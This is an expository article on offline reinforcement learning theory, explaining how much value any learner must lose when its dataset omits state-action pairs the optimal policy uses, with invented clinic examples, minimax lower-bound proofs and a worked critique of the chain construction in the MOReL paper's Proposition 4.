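# How much value offline reinforcement learning must lose when its dataset misses part of the state-action space

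## What does it mean for a dataset to leave state-action pairs unseen?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each decision earns a reward and changes the situation in which the next one is made. Usually a program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must choose a policy, a rule for acting, using only a fixed dataset of past interactions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the need for this approach to settings where people are part of the environment. An accurate simulator of a patient is hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real patients may harm some of them before it has learned much. Learning from records of ordinary medical care avoids both problems. Reinforcement learning in healthcare is usually offline for such reasons, according to *The Evidence Ladder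 for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026).

Data collected in ordinary practice has gaps. Suppose a clinic treats a chronic illness with two drugs, A and B. Patients arrive either acutely ill or well, and the doctors have always given the acutely ill ones A. A learner with the clinic's records can estimate how acute patients fare on A and compare the two drugs in patients who are well, but it has no record of an acute patient on B. If B is the better drug for acute patients, the best policy gives them a treatment whose effect on them was never recorded. How much a learner must lose for this reason can be stated fairly exactly, but that requires some definitions.

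### The decision problem and its records

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Rewards lie between −R and R for some fixed number R.

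In the clinic, a state is the patient's condition at a monthly visit and an action is a choice of drug. One patient in five starts out acute and the others start out well. With R = 1, the full MDP, which the learner does not know, looks like this:

| Condition | Drug | Reward at this visit | Condition at next visit | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | A | 0 | Acute | Yes |
| Acute | B | 0 | Well | No |
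| Well | A | 1 | Well | Yes |
| Well | B | 0.5 (side effects) | Well | Yes |

The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, so a patient who earns 1 at every visit contributes a value of 10. The sum 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon. Every policy's value lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ).

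The optimal policy π* gives B to acute patients and A to everyone else. An acute patient then earns nothing at the first visit and 1 at each later one, for a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Across all patients the value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. This policy is stationary, meaning its action depends only on the current state. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind, a standard result restated in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

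The dataset D is a list of records (s, a, r, s′), each giving a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced the records is the logging policy, or behaviour policy. At the clinic it gives A to acute patients and, say, tosses a coin for the others. The unseen set U contains every state-action pair that never occurs in D, here only (acute, B). *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem in much the same way, but uses U_D for this set and U for a smaller one, the pairs whose outcomes a learned model cannot reliably predict.

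A learner turns D into a policy π̂, whose suboptimality is J(π*) − J(π̂). A learner that relies only on what the records support will give A to everyone. That policy has a value of 8, so its suboptimality is 1.8. It is still better than the logging policy, whose value is 6 because the doctors' coin tosses reduce well patients' reward by a quarter.

### Occupancy and hitting time

The unseen set is only a list, and a pair on the list does no harm if the optimal policy has no use for it. What matters is how much the optimal policy relies on U. The usual measure is occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on a pair:

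d(s, a) = (1−γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1 over all pairs. The occupancy of a set U, written d(U), is the sum of the occupancies of the pairs in it.

Under the clinic's optimal policy, one patient in five visits (acute, B) at time 0 and never again, so d*(acute, B) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. All other visits are to (well, A). Patients who start well contribute 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8, and those who start acute contribute 0.1 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.18, so d*(well, A) = 0.98.

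The unseen pair makes up only 2% of the optimal policy's occupancy, although a fifth of patients need it, because a single visit at time 0 adds only 1−γ to the occupancy, however much reward depends on it. The suboptimality of 1.8 equals 0.02 × 10 × 9. Multiplying the occupancy, 0.02, by the effective horizon, 10, recovers the fifth of patients who face the choice, and each of them loses 9, which is nearly another effective horizon's worth of reward. This is how the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ)², enters bounds on offline learning. With γ = 0.99, the same clinic has an occupancy of just 0.002 on the unseen pair and a loss of 19.8.

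A second measure depends only on when a policy first uses an unseen pair. The hitting time T is the first step at which the policy uses a pair in U, or infinity if it never does. The discount factor γᵀ is 1 if this happens at step 0, shrinks the later it happens, and is 0 if it never happens. Its average, E[γᵀ], is the discounted chance of reaching U. At the clinic, T is 0 for a fifth of patients and infinite for the rest, so E[γᵀ] = 0.2.

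Kidambi and colleagues prove that, for any policy,

E[γᵀ] ≤ d(U)/(1−γ)

The right-hand side sums the discounted weight of every visit to U, including the first. The two sides are equal when a policy visits U at most once, as at the clinic, where 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Visits after the first raise the occupancy but don't change the hitting time.

Both quantities can be interpreted without discounting. If the patient leaves the clinic for good with probability 1−γ after each visit, occupancy is the probability that the patient's last visit falls on a given pair, and E[γᵀ] is the probability that the patient reaches U before leaving.

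### Comparing the optimal policy with the data

Much of the theory measures coverage with a ratio. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat each record's state-action pair as an independent draw from a data distribution μ. The concentrability coefficient C* is the largest value of d*(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs, where d* is the occupancy of the optimal policy. It equals 1 when μ matches d*, and it grows as data become sparser on pairs that the optimal policy visits. Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as 0 and any other number divided by 0 as infinity, so in a finite MDP, C* is infinite exactly when the optimal policy visits a pair that has zero probability under μ.

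At the clinic, the ratio for (acute, B) is 0.02/0, so C* is infinite. If one record in a thousand were of an acute patient on B, the ratio would be 0.02/0.001 = 20. With no such records, C* would be infinite even if only one patient in a million arrived acute, so an infinite C* does not measure the size of the gap.

An infinite C* rules out a general guarantee of getting close to the optimum without other knowledge, but the data may still be enough to find a better policy. C* is infinite at the clinic, for example, yet the records are enough to raise the value from 6 to 8. Jiang and Xie show that a suitably cautious algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even when the optimal policy is not among them. Steier (2025) writes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent policy improvement is impossible when C* is infinite unless further assumptions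 are made, which is too strong if taken literally.

### Why a pair goes missing

A state-action pair can be missing because the logging policy never produces it, or because it is rare and the sample was too small to include it. Epidemiologists face the same two situations when they estimate treatment effects. They use the term "positivity" for the assumption that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

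Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives an invented example of a prenatal programme that only tertiary (specialist) hospitals have adopted. In tertiary hospitals, neonatal deaths run at 2.3 per 1,000 births with or without the programme. In non-tertiary hospitals they run at 2.9, and nobody knows what the programme would do there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type estimates an effect of zero, but that estimate describes only tertiary hospitals. The gap is structural if non-tertiary hospitals lack the infrastructure to run the programme, and accidental if the sample included only a few of them and none happened to use it.

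*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out that even an infinite sample would not fill a structural gap. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives a clinical example. Doctors avoid giving NSAIDs, a common family of painkillers, to people with heart failure. If they never prescribe them to these patients, no number of records will contain the combination.

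An accidental gap tends to close as the dataset grows. If one record in a thousand pairs an acute patient with drug B, then 500 independent records miss the pair with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and 5,000 records miss it with probability below 1%. The pair may belong to U, but C* is still finite because it depends on the distribution behind the data, not on the records drawn.

It is impossible to tell from the records alone which kind of gap a dataset has. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give the example of a table of 246 people in four groups, in one of which all 15 members took the action under study. The same table could come from a population where people in that group cannot do otherwise, or from one where each has a 1% chance of doing otherwise. They call the sample unlucky in the second case, but 15 such people will all take the action about 86% of the time.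 Telling the two cases apart requires background knowledge. Even then the distinction can be unclear, because doctors sometimes prescribe a forbidden drug by mistake, which makes its probability tiny but not zero. And when a variable such as age is continuous, a larger sample does not fill every gap, since there are always exact values that nobody in it has.

It also matters why the doctors acted as they did. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* cautions that no offline learning method removes the need to ask this, or to ask which relevant facts the records omit. The clinic's doctors may have avoided giving B to acute patients because they knew it was dangerous, in which case the optimal policy does not use that pair either and the gap is harmless. But they may instead have kept to A out of habit, and the records would be the same either way.

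### What a worst-case lower bound claims

A learner, for the purposes of the theory, is any procedure that turns a dataset into a policy. A worst-case lower bound, also called a minimax lower bound, concerns all learners at once, together with a stated class of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues write the relevant quantity as

inf over learners, sup over problems, of E[J(π*) − J(π̂)]

A learner's worst-case loss is its average loss on the problem in the class where that average is highest. A lower bound limits how small any learner can make this worst-case loss, so every learner loses at least the stated amount, on average, on at least one problem in the class.

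The problem may differ from learner to learner, and on any particular problem some learner may lose nothing. A rule that always tries the unseen drug loses nothing at the clinic described above. At another clinic with identical records, B might leave acute patients permanently ill, with a reward of −1 at each later visit, and the same rule would lose 1.8. Lower-bound proofs use families of problems like this pair. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), for example, the proof uses problems that differ only in the rewards of actions absent from the dataset.

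A lower bound therefore does not predict the loss at a given clinic or at a typical one. The bound also depends on the class of problems considered. A pharmacologist with good reason to think that B is safe for acute patients can rule out some of those problems, and the bound for the smaller class may be lower.

An upper bound, by contrast, guarantees that a particular algorithm loses no more than a given amount on any problem in the class. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains both bounds in terms of how much data a learner needs, but the same logic applies to loss. Theorists try to close the gap between the bounds by finding harder problems, which raise the lower bound, and better algorithms, which reduce the upper bound. An algorithm whose upper bound matches the lower bound is called "minimax optimal".

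For years, most guarantees in offline reinforcement learning assumed that the dataset covered the state-action space. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) credits Munos and Szepesvári (2008) with guarantees for data that sufficiently cover all state-action pairs. Much of the later work required a bounded ratio between each policy's occupancy and the data distribution, even for bad policies. This ratio can be very large. Jiang and Xie describe a problem shaped like a branching tree, where each sequence of actions leads to its own end point. With two actions and 20 steps, some policy has a ratio of at least 2²⁰, or about a million, however one collects the data.

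A milder assumption requires the dataset to cover only the state-action pairs that an optimal policy uses. Kidambi and colleagues note that the earlier results they compare with their own assumed d*(U) was zero. They studied the case where it is positive, and gave a guarantee for their algorithm and a worst-case lower bound on the loss of any learner. As Rashidinejad and colleagues observe, that lower bound depends only on the mismatch between the pairs in the dataset and those the optimal policy uses, not on the size of the dataset.

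## Why can no learner avoid losing value on unseen pairs?

The two clinics have identical records, but drug B makes acute patients well at one and harms them at the other. If a learner's policy gives an acute patient B with probability q, it loses 1.8 × (1−q) where B works, because some acute patients still get A, and 1.8 × q where B harms. Identical records lead the learner to the same q at both clinics, so the two losses add up to 1.8 and at least one of them must be 0.9 or more. A policy that gives each drug with probability 0.5 loses exactly 0.9 at either clinic, so 0.9 is the smallest loss that a learner can guarantee without knowing which clinic it faces.

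A learner can lose much more value than this on other problems. At the clinics, drug A is a tolerable fallback and there is only one untried drug. The loss grows if the logged action has the lowest possible value and the learner has to choose among several unseen actions.

### A problem with a single decision

Consider an MDP with three states, u, G and B, where B now stands for a bad state, not a drug. G and B are absorbing, so no action leads out of them. Each step earns R at G and −R at B, whatever the action. The choice of action matters only at u, where the logging policy always takes action 0 and never takes any of the m other actions. Exactly one of these m actions leads to G. An episode starts at u with probability p and at G otherwise.

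| State | Action | Reward | Next state | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | B | Yes |
| u | The right one of 1, …, m | 0 | G | No |
| u | Any other of 1, …, m | 0 | B | No |
| G | Any | R | G | Yes |
| B | Any | −R | B | Yes |

The problem has m versions, one for each action that could be the right one. In version j, action j leads to G. The logging policy is the same in every version. It takes action 0 at u and tries every action at G and B. Some logged episodes start at G, even when p = 1 and the learned policy's episodes never start there. With enough records, the unseen set U consists of the m pairs (u, 1), …, (u, m).

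This problem has no noise, so a single record of a state-action pair reveals everything about it. Any loss therefore comes from missing pairs, not from poor estimates.

### The proof

First, the data have the same distribution in all m versions. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of each starting state, each action the logging policy took, and each reward and next state that followed. The versions have the same starting-state distribution and the same logging policy. They differ only in where actions 1 to m lead from u, and no record contains one of those transitions, so every factor in the product is the same in all versions.

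More data would not change this, because even an infinite dataset could reveal only the starting states, the logging policy and the outcome of every logged pair, which are the same in all m versions. Kidambi and colleagues assume that their algorithm is given the reward function, but that would not help here either, because the versions differ only in their transitions.

The second step limits how often a learner can be right. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines an offline learner as any map from datasets to policies. The map may be random, and the policies may depend on the history of the episode. The proof covers all such learners. Let qⱼ be the probability that the learned policy takes action j at u, taken over the randomness in the dataset, the learner and the policy. Since the data have the same distribution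 in every version, qⱼ does not depend on the version. Access to the history makes no difference, because an episode can visit u only at its first step, when there is no history.

The probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₘ add up to 1, so q₁ + … + qₘ is at most 1. In version j, the learned policy takes the right action with probability qⱼ. The average over the m versions is (q₁ + … + qₘ)/m, which is at most 1/m. So in at least one version, the learned policy takes the right action with probability at most 1/m.

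The right action earns nothing at u and R at every later step, so its value is γR + γ²R + … = γR/(1−γ). A wrong action earns −R at every later step, so its value is −γR/(1−γ). Choosing a wrong action at u therefore loses 2γR/(1−γ) in value.

It remains to express the loss in terms of occupancy. In version j the optimal policy uses the unseen pair (u, j) at time 0 with probability p, and never again. Its occupancy of U, written ε from here on, is therefore (1−γ)p. The learned policy's loss in version j is p × (1−qⱼ) × 2γR/(1−γ). Replacing p by ε/(1−γ), and choosing a version where qⱼ is at most 1/m, gives

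E[J(π*) − J(π̂)] ≥ (1 − 1/m) × 2γRε/(1−γ)²

Kidambi and colleagues derived a bound of the same form, smaller by a logarithmic factor, from a longer chain of states.

The bound is tight for this family of problems, because a learner that picks uniformly at random among the m unseen actions loses exactly this amount in every version. Sticking to the logged action is worse. It leads to B in the records, so the learner loses the full 2γRε/(1−γ)². When m = 1 the bound is zero, because a learner that knows one of the actions leads to G can find it by elimination. The two-clinic example avoids this problem because the only untried drug might be harmful.

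### What the loss amounts to

Let γ = 0.99, R = 1 and p = 0.1. Values then range from −100 to 100, and ε is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. An episode that starts at u has a return of 99 if the policy takes the right action and −99 if it takes a wrong one. One episode in ten starts at u, so a policy that always takes a wrong action there loses 0.1 × 198 = 19.8 in value.

With two unseen actions, every learner loses at least half of this, or 9.9, in one of the two versions, and with ten, at least nine tenths, or about 17.8, in one of the ten versions. The optimal policy's value is 99.9, and the best value a learner can guarantee is 90.0 for m = 2 and about 82.1 for m = 10.

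These losses are averages. A policy that always takes the same unseen action at u loses nothing in one version and the full 19.8 in each of the others. In those other versions, nine in ten episodes lose nothing and one in ten loses as much as possible.

In the bound, 1 − 1/m is the probability of guessing wrong, and 2R is the difference between the best and worst rewards at a single step. The single factor of γ appears because the consequences begin one step after the decision. One of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) converts the occupancy ε back into p, the probability of ever facing the decision, as in the clinic example. The other is the effective horizon over which the consequences last.

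As at the clinic, a pair with a tiny occupancy can matter this much because the reward that depends on the visit comes later. After the right action, the optimal policy spends the rest of the episode at G, where every pair is in the records, so none of that time adds to ε. A learner has the exact values of the good state G and the bad state B. All the later reward depends on whether it picks the action that leads to G, and the only information it lacks is which action that is.

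The loss grows with the square of the effective horizon only if an unseen action has lasting consequences. Suppose instead that every action at u leads to G, and that the choice affects only the reward at u, which is R for the right action and −R for the others. The optimal policy's unseen occupancy is still (1−γ)p, but a mistake now reduces the return by only 2R. The bound becomes (1 − 1/m) × 2Rε/(1−γ), which has only one factor of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and m = 2, the loss falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

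The table below shows the effect of the horizon when the occupancy is held fixed, with ε = 0.001 and R = 1.

| γ | Effective horizon | p | Range of values | Least loss, m = 2 | Least loss, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 999 | 1,798 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon raises the loss about a hundredfold. Part of that increase only reflects the wider range of values, so it is fairer to compare losses as a share of the range. For m = 2, the loss is about 0.5% of the range in the top row, 5% in the middle row and 50% in the bottom row. A thousandth of the optimal policy's occupancy can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the horizon.

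### Why the formula stops at ε = 1−γ

In the bottom row p is 1, its largest possible value. An episode visits u only at time 0, which accounts for a share 1−γ of the total discounted time, so ε cannot exceed 1−γ in this construction.

At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01. At that limit, every episode starts at u, and the loss is at least 99 for m = 2 and about 178 for m = 10, out of a range of 200. Yet 99% of the optimal policy's occupancy is still at G, which the dataset covers because some logged episodes started there.

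A loss proportional to ε/(1−γ)² could not continue much beyond this point in any construction. At ε = 0.02 and m = 10 the formula would give about 356, which is more than the difference between the best and the worst possible policy. For larger ε the bound levels off instead. If the class contains every problem whose optimal policy has an unseen occupancy of at most ε, it still contains the problems with occupancy 1−γ, and their losses remain possible. The bound for any ε is then

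(1 − 1/m) × 2γR/(1−γ) × min(1, ε/(1−γ))

Kidambi and colleagues extend their own bound to larger values of ε in the same way.

### Similar arguments in other proofs

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, use two problems that resemble the case m = 2 but differ from each other in rewards rather than transitions. A good policy has probability √ε of reaching the state with the unseen actions, where ε is now a target accuracy. One of the two unseen actions earns 1/2, and every other action earns nothing. The data have the same distribution in both problems, so any policy learned from the data alone loses at least 3√ε/16 on one of them. This bound has no horizon factor because the episode ends right after the choice.

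The same reasoning can also favour caution. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* gives an example in which one state has a logged action that earns 0 and two unseen actions, one earning 1 and the other −2. Swapping the two unseen rewards leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Averaged over the versions, an unseen action earns −1/2, so a learner should keep to the logged one. At u, by contrast, a guess is better because the logged action is certain to lead to disaster. In the paper's proof, an episode also reaches the hard problem only with a small probability, which scales the loss down just as p does here.

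When the data do cover the optimal policy, lower bounds rely on problems that are only hard to tell apart, not impossible. Rashidinejad and colleagues compare two bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, using data that include both actions of each. They apply Le Cam's two-point method, which bounds a learner's loss from below by how hard it is to tell two problems apart from the data. More data make any two fixed problems easier to tell apart, so the proof has to bring the bandits' rewards closer together as the dataset grows, which reduces the loss it can establish.

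The same happens in MDPs with a finite concentrability coefficient C*. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a learner may need on the order of S × C*/((1−γ)³α²) records to come within α of the optimum, where S is the number of states. Four times as many records would then allow half the loss. But no number of records can distinguish the versions of the problem at u, so their loss does not shrink with more data.

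### What "must lose" means

As with any worst-case bound, the version of the MDP on which a learner loses the stated amount may depend on the learner. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) makes this dependence explicit in its lower bound, under which, for any algorithm's output, there exist an MDP and a dataset on which that output does badly.

Kidambi and colleagues' lower bound has to be about a family of problems that differ in which action is right, because on any single problem a program could ignore its data and always take the action that happens to be right. They instead word the bound as if one MDP were hard for any policy learned solely from the dataset.

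A learner that guesses correctly cannot tell that it did, because any check it could run on the dataset would have the same probability of each result in all m versions. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano call this kind of learning unverifiable, meaning that an algorithm may return a nearly optimal policy without being able to guarantee that it is one.

Every learner's expected loss is at least the bound even when the version is picked at random, with all m equally likely, so the proof does not need an adversary who picks it after seeing the learner. Outside knowledge can reduce this average. In the example with ten unseen actions, if past experience shows that action 1 is right with probability 0.9, a learner that always takes action 1 has an expected loss of 1.98. Its worst-case loss is still 19.8, because it fails completely whenever another action is right.

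The worst case also includes an adversarially chosen logging policy. A policy that tried actions at random at u would soon have found the right action. Xiao and colleagues object that lower bounds with such an adversarial choice leave open how well a good logging policy would do, and they study that question for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Even with the best logging policy chosen in advance, the number of episodes needed can grow as A raised to the smaller of S−1 and H. Their objection matters to someone planning to collect data, but a learner given a hospital's existing records has no say in the logging policy.

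The proof requires the logging policy to be the same in every version. If doctors avoid a drug only where it does harm, the versions produce different data, and the doctors' choices are evidence about the drug. A learner can use that evidence only if the doctors are known to behave this way. Otherwise, the class must also include problems where they avoid the drug out of habit, and the bound applies again.

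## How does the published chain construction work, and does its proof hold?

Kidambi and colleagues obtain their lower bound from a problem in which every mistake can be undone, unlike the problem at u, where one wrong action is final. The learner must make many consecutive choices without data, and each wrong one sends it back some distance, so it almost never reaches the end in time.

### The statement

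Their result is Proposition 4 of the MOReL paper. Write L for log(1/(1−γ)), with natural logarithms. For any discount factor γ in [0.95, 1) and any ε between 0 and (1−γ)/L, there is an MDP with rewards between −R and R, a starting distribution, an optimal policy and a logging policy such that

- the optimal policy's occupancy of the unseen set, d*(U), is at most ε, and
- any policy π̂ learned solely from the dataset satisfies J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ Rε / (4(1−γ)²L).

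At γ = 0.99, L is about 4.6, so ε can be at most about 0.0022. With R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.54. The single-decision problem with two unseen actions gave 9.9 for the same numbers.

As before, the statement makes sense only for a family of MDPs with identical data, in which the hard member depends on the learner.

### The chain

The MDP is a chain of k+1 states, numbered from 1, where k is 10L rounded to a whole number (46 at γ = 0.99). Each state has three actions, one of which is right. In states 1 to k, the right action leads to the next state. In state k+1, it earns a reward of R and keeps the agent there. All other rewards are 0.

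An episode starts at state 1 with probability p₀ = ε/((1−γ)L) and at the last state otherwise. From state 1, the optimal policy takes k steps to reach the last state and then earns R at every step, for a discounted return of γᵏR/(1−γ).

The dataset contains only three different transitions, however many records it has:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right one | 0 | 2 |
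| 2 | a₂, a wrong one | 0 | 1 |
| k+1 | The right one | R | k+1 |

A logged episode that starts at state 1 moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever, and one that starts at the last state stays there. The learner can therefore infer from the data where the reward is and how to collect it, but the data include no actions taken in states 3 to k.

The proof then relies on "permuting the actions". Swapping the labels of unseen actions changes which policy is optimal without changing the dataset. Any of the three actions could be optimal in each of states 3 to k, and either of the two unseen actions could be optimal in state 2. At γ = 0.99, this gives 2 × 3⁴⁴ versions of the chain, or about 2 × 10²¹.

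### Why a learner almost never arrives

Any stationary policy that a learner might return for this dataset gives at least one of the three actions a probability of 1/3 or less in each of the states 3 to k. At state 2, it gives at least one of the two unseen actions a probability of 1/2 or less. For each such policy, some version of the chain makes exactly these actions the right ones.

How long the policy takes in that version depends on where wrong actions lead. The proof's text mentions one wrong move, from state 2 to state 1, so wrong actions could lead either one step back or to the start of the chain. The argument works under either rule.

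Suppose first that every wrong action leads back to the start. The policy then has to make k−1 right choices in a row, from state 2 to state k. It does so with probability at most 1/2 × (1/3)ᵏ⁻².

Under the second rule, a wrong action leads only one step back. The policy can recover from a mistake, but in states 3 to k it moves back at least twice as often as it moves forward. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with unfavourable odds tries to reach a target before going broke. By the standard formula, the probability of getting from state 2 to the last state before falling back to state 1 is at most 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The limit for the first rule is smaller, so 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ holds under both rules.

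For k = 46, that chance is about one in 35 trillion per attempt, and the effective horizon is 100 steps, so in the worst version the policy practically never reaches the reward from state 1.

The argument requires a stationary policy. One with memory could note which actions had failed and climb the chain much faster.

### The final subtraction

Let τ be the step at which the learned policy first reaches the last state, in an episode that starts at state 1. Episodes that start at the last state give the learner no disadvantage, because the right action there is in the records. The loss is therefore at least

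p₀ × R/(1−γ) × (γᵏ − E[γ^τ])

The bracket is the difference in how much each policy loses to discounting before its first reward. Kidambi and colleagues say this difference is at least 1/4. Substituting ε/((1−γ)L) for p₀ then gives the published bound, Rε/(4(1−γ)²L).

Three steps in this proof fail as printed. The problems described below come from working through the calculation, not from a published critique.

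### The optimal policy uses the unseen pairs too often

Proposition 4 requires an unseen occupancy of at most ε. Starting from state 1, the optimal policy uses a logged pair at time 0 and then k−1 unseen pairs, at times 1 to k−1. Its unseen occupancy is

d*(U) = (1−γ) × p₀ × (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = p₀(γ − γᵏ)

When γ is close to 1, discounting along the chain is slight, so each of these pairs adds about (1−γ)p₀ = ε/L. There are about 10L of them, so the total is about 10ε.

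| γ | k | Unseen occupancy of the optimal policy | γᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 4.9ε | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 7.8ε | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 69 | 9.5ε | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 | 92 | 9.8ε | 0.99 |

The printed chain is therefore outside the class of problems the proposition describes. Dividing p₀ by 10 reduces the occupancy to at most ε for every γ in the range, but it also divides the loss by 10, so the factor 1/4 in the bound becomes 1/40.

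### The inequality fails for the smaller discount factors

With natural logarithms, Kidambi and colleagues' estimate of the bracket reaches 1/4 only when γ is at least about 0.989. At γ = 0.95, the lowest value the proposition allows, the estimate is negative, so the subtraction does not establish any loss.

Rough estimates cause part of the shortfall, but sharper ones can't remove all of it. At γ = 0.95 the optimal policy takes 30 steps to reach the reward, and 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21. Even if the learner never reached the reward, the bracket would be only 0.21, below 1/4. With exact values, the chain reaches 1/4 when γ is about 0.96 or higher. A constant of 1/5 instead of 1/4 works for the whole range.

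The value of γ matters for this chain, although one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Kidambi and colleagues, who asked why γ had to be at least 0.95, assumed that any value not too close to zero would do. The chain's length grows only logarithmically with the effective horizon, so crossing it takes up a small part of a long horizon but most of a short one. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, fewer than the 30 that the optimal policy needs.

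### A long average wait does not rule out an early arrival

The third problem concerns E[γ^τ], the learner's part of the bracket. The proof bounds the expected walking time from below and then uses that expected time as the exponent of γ. But γˣ is a convex function of x, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^E[τ]

The proof needs an upper bound on E[γ^τ], but this inequality gives only a lower bound. The expected arrival time can be long even when many episodes reach the reward early. For example, if a policy reaches the reward at step 46 in half of its episodes and never in the others, its expected arrival time is infinite, so γ^E[τ] is 0, but E[γ^τ] is 0.31 when γ = 0.99.

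The probability of an early arrival is the right quantity to bound. For any number of steps n,

E[γ^τ] ≤ Pr(τ ≤ n) + γⁿ

because γ^τ is at most 1 if the policy arrives by step n and at most γⁿ if it arrives later. In n steps the policy can make at most n attempts from state 1, each of which succeeds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. So Pr(τ ≤ n) is at most n/2ᵏ⁻¹.

At γ = 0.99 and n = 10,000, the first term is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the second is about 10⁻⁴⁴. At γ = 0.95 and n = 400, their sum is below one in a million. In general, with n = 1/(1−γ)², the first term shrinks roughly as the fifth power of 1−γ, and the second shrinks faster than any power. The learner's part of the bracket is therefore negligible throughout the range, and the conclusion that the published proof drew from the expected time is correct.

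### What survives

With all three repairs, the chain gives a loss of at least Rε/(50(1−γ)²L) for every γ in [0.95, 1), and the constant 1/50 improves to 1/40 once γ reaches about 0.96. Apart from the logarithmic factor L, the bound still grows in proportion to ε and to 1/(1−γ)².

The proposition is also true with its printed factor of 1/4, although the chain doesn't prove it. The single-decision problem with two unseen actions has an unseen occupancy of exactly ε and forces a loss of at least γRε/(1−γ)². Since γ is at least 0.95 and L is at least about 3, this lower bound is more than eleven times the printed one. The single-decision problem also covers learners whose policies have memory, which the chain does not.

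### Where the logarithm comes from

Kidambi and colleagues compare their lower bound with a guarantee for their algorithm, which loses at most 2R × d*(U)/(1−γ)² when the dataset is large enough and the planning is exact. The guarantee allows the model to generalise, so the unseen set U may be smaller than the set of pairs missing from the data. If the model learns nothing about missing pairs, the two sets are the same and the bounds are directly comparable.

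For γ = 0.999, R = 1 and ε = 0.0001, which is within the permitted range, L is 6.9. The printed lower bound is then 100/(4 × 6.9), or about 3.6, and the upper bound is 200, which is larger by a factor of 8L, or about 55. A factor of 2 arises because the chain uses only rewards from 0 to R, half of the permitted range. The 1/4 in the proof contributes a factor of 4, and the remaining factor is L.

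That last factor comes from the length of the chain. A mistake on the chain is reversible, so a single hard choice would not delay a learner for long. The number of attempts grows exponentially with k and has to exceed the effective horizon, so k must grow at least in proportion to L. But the optimal policy has to walk the whole chain, and every step through an unseen pair adds to its occupancy of unseen pairs. To keep that occupancy at ε, episodes can start at state 1 only about 1/k times as often as they could start at u in the single-decision problem. The learner loses up to a full horizon's worth of reward in either problem, but it faces the difficulty much less often on the chain.

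Setting the length to 10L makes this worse than necessary. At γ = 0.999 the chain has k = 69, but even k = 20 would give a learner less than one chance in 500,000 on each attempt, compared with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The table compares the two lengths with the other bounds, again for R = 1 and ε = 0.0001. For the chains, p₀ is set so that the optimal policy's unseen occupancy is exactly ε.

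| Bound or problem | Loss |
|---|---|
| Printed lower bound, factor 1/4 | 3.6 |
| Lower bound after dividing p₀ by 10, factor 1/40 | 0.36 |
| Chain with k = 69, worst version | 1.4 |
| Chain with k = 20, worst version | About 5 |
| Single decision, two unseen actions | 99.9 |
| Single decision, ten unseen actions | 179.8 |
| Upper bound | 200 |

A wrong action in the single-decision problem is final, so the optimal policy uses only one unseen pair and no chain is needed. The logarithm therefore comes from the chain rather than from offline learning in general. The abstract of the latest version of the paper by Kidambi and colleagues calls the algorithm minimax optimal "up to log factors", but the single-decision problem makes that qualification unnecessary.

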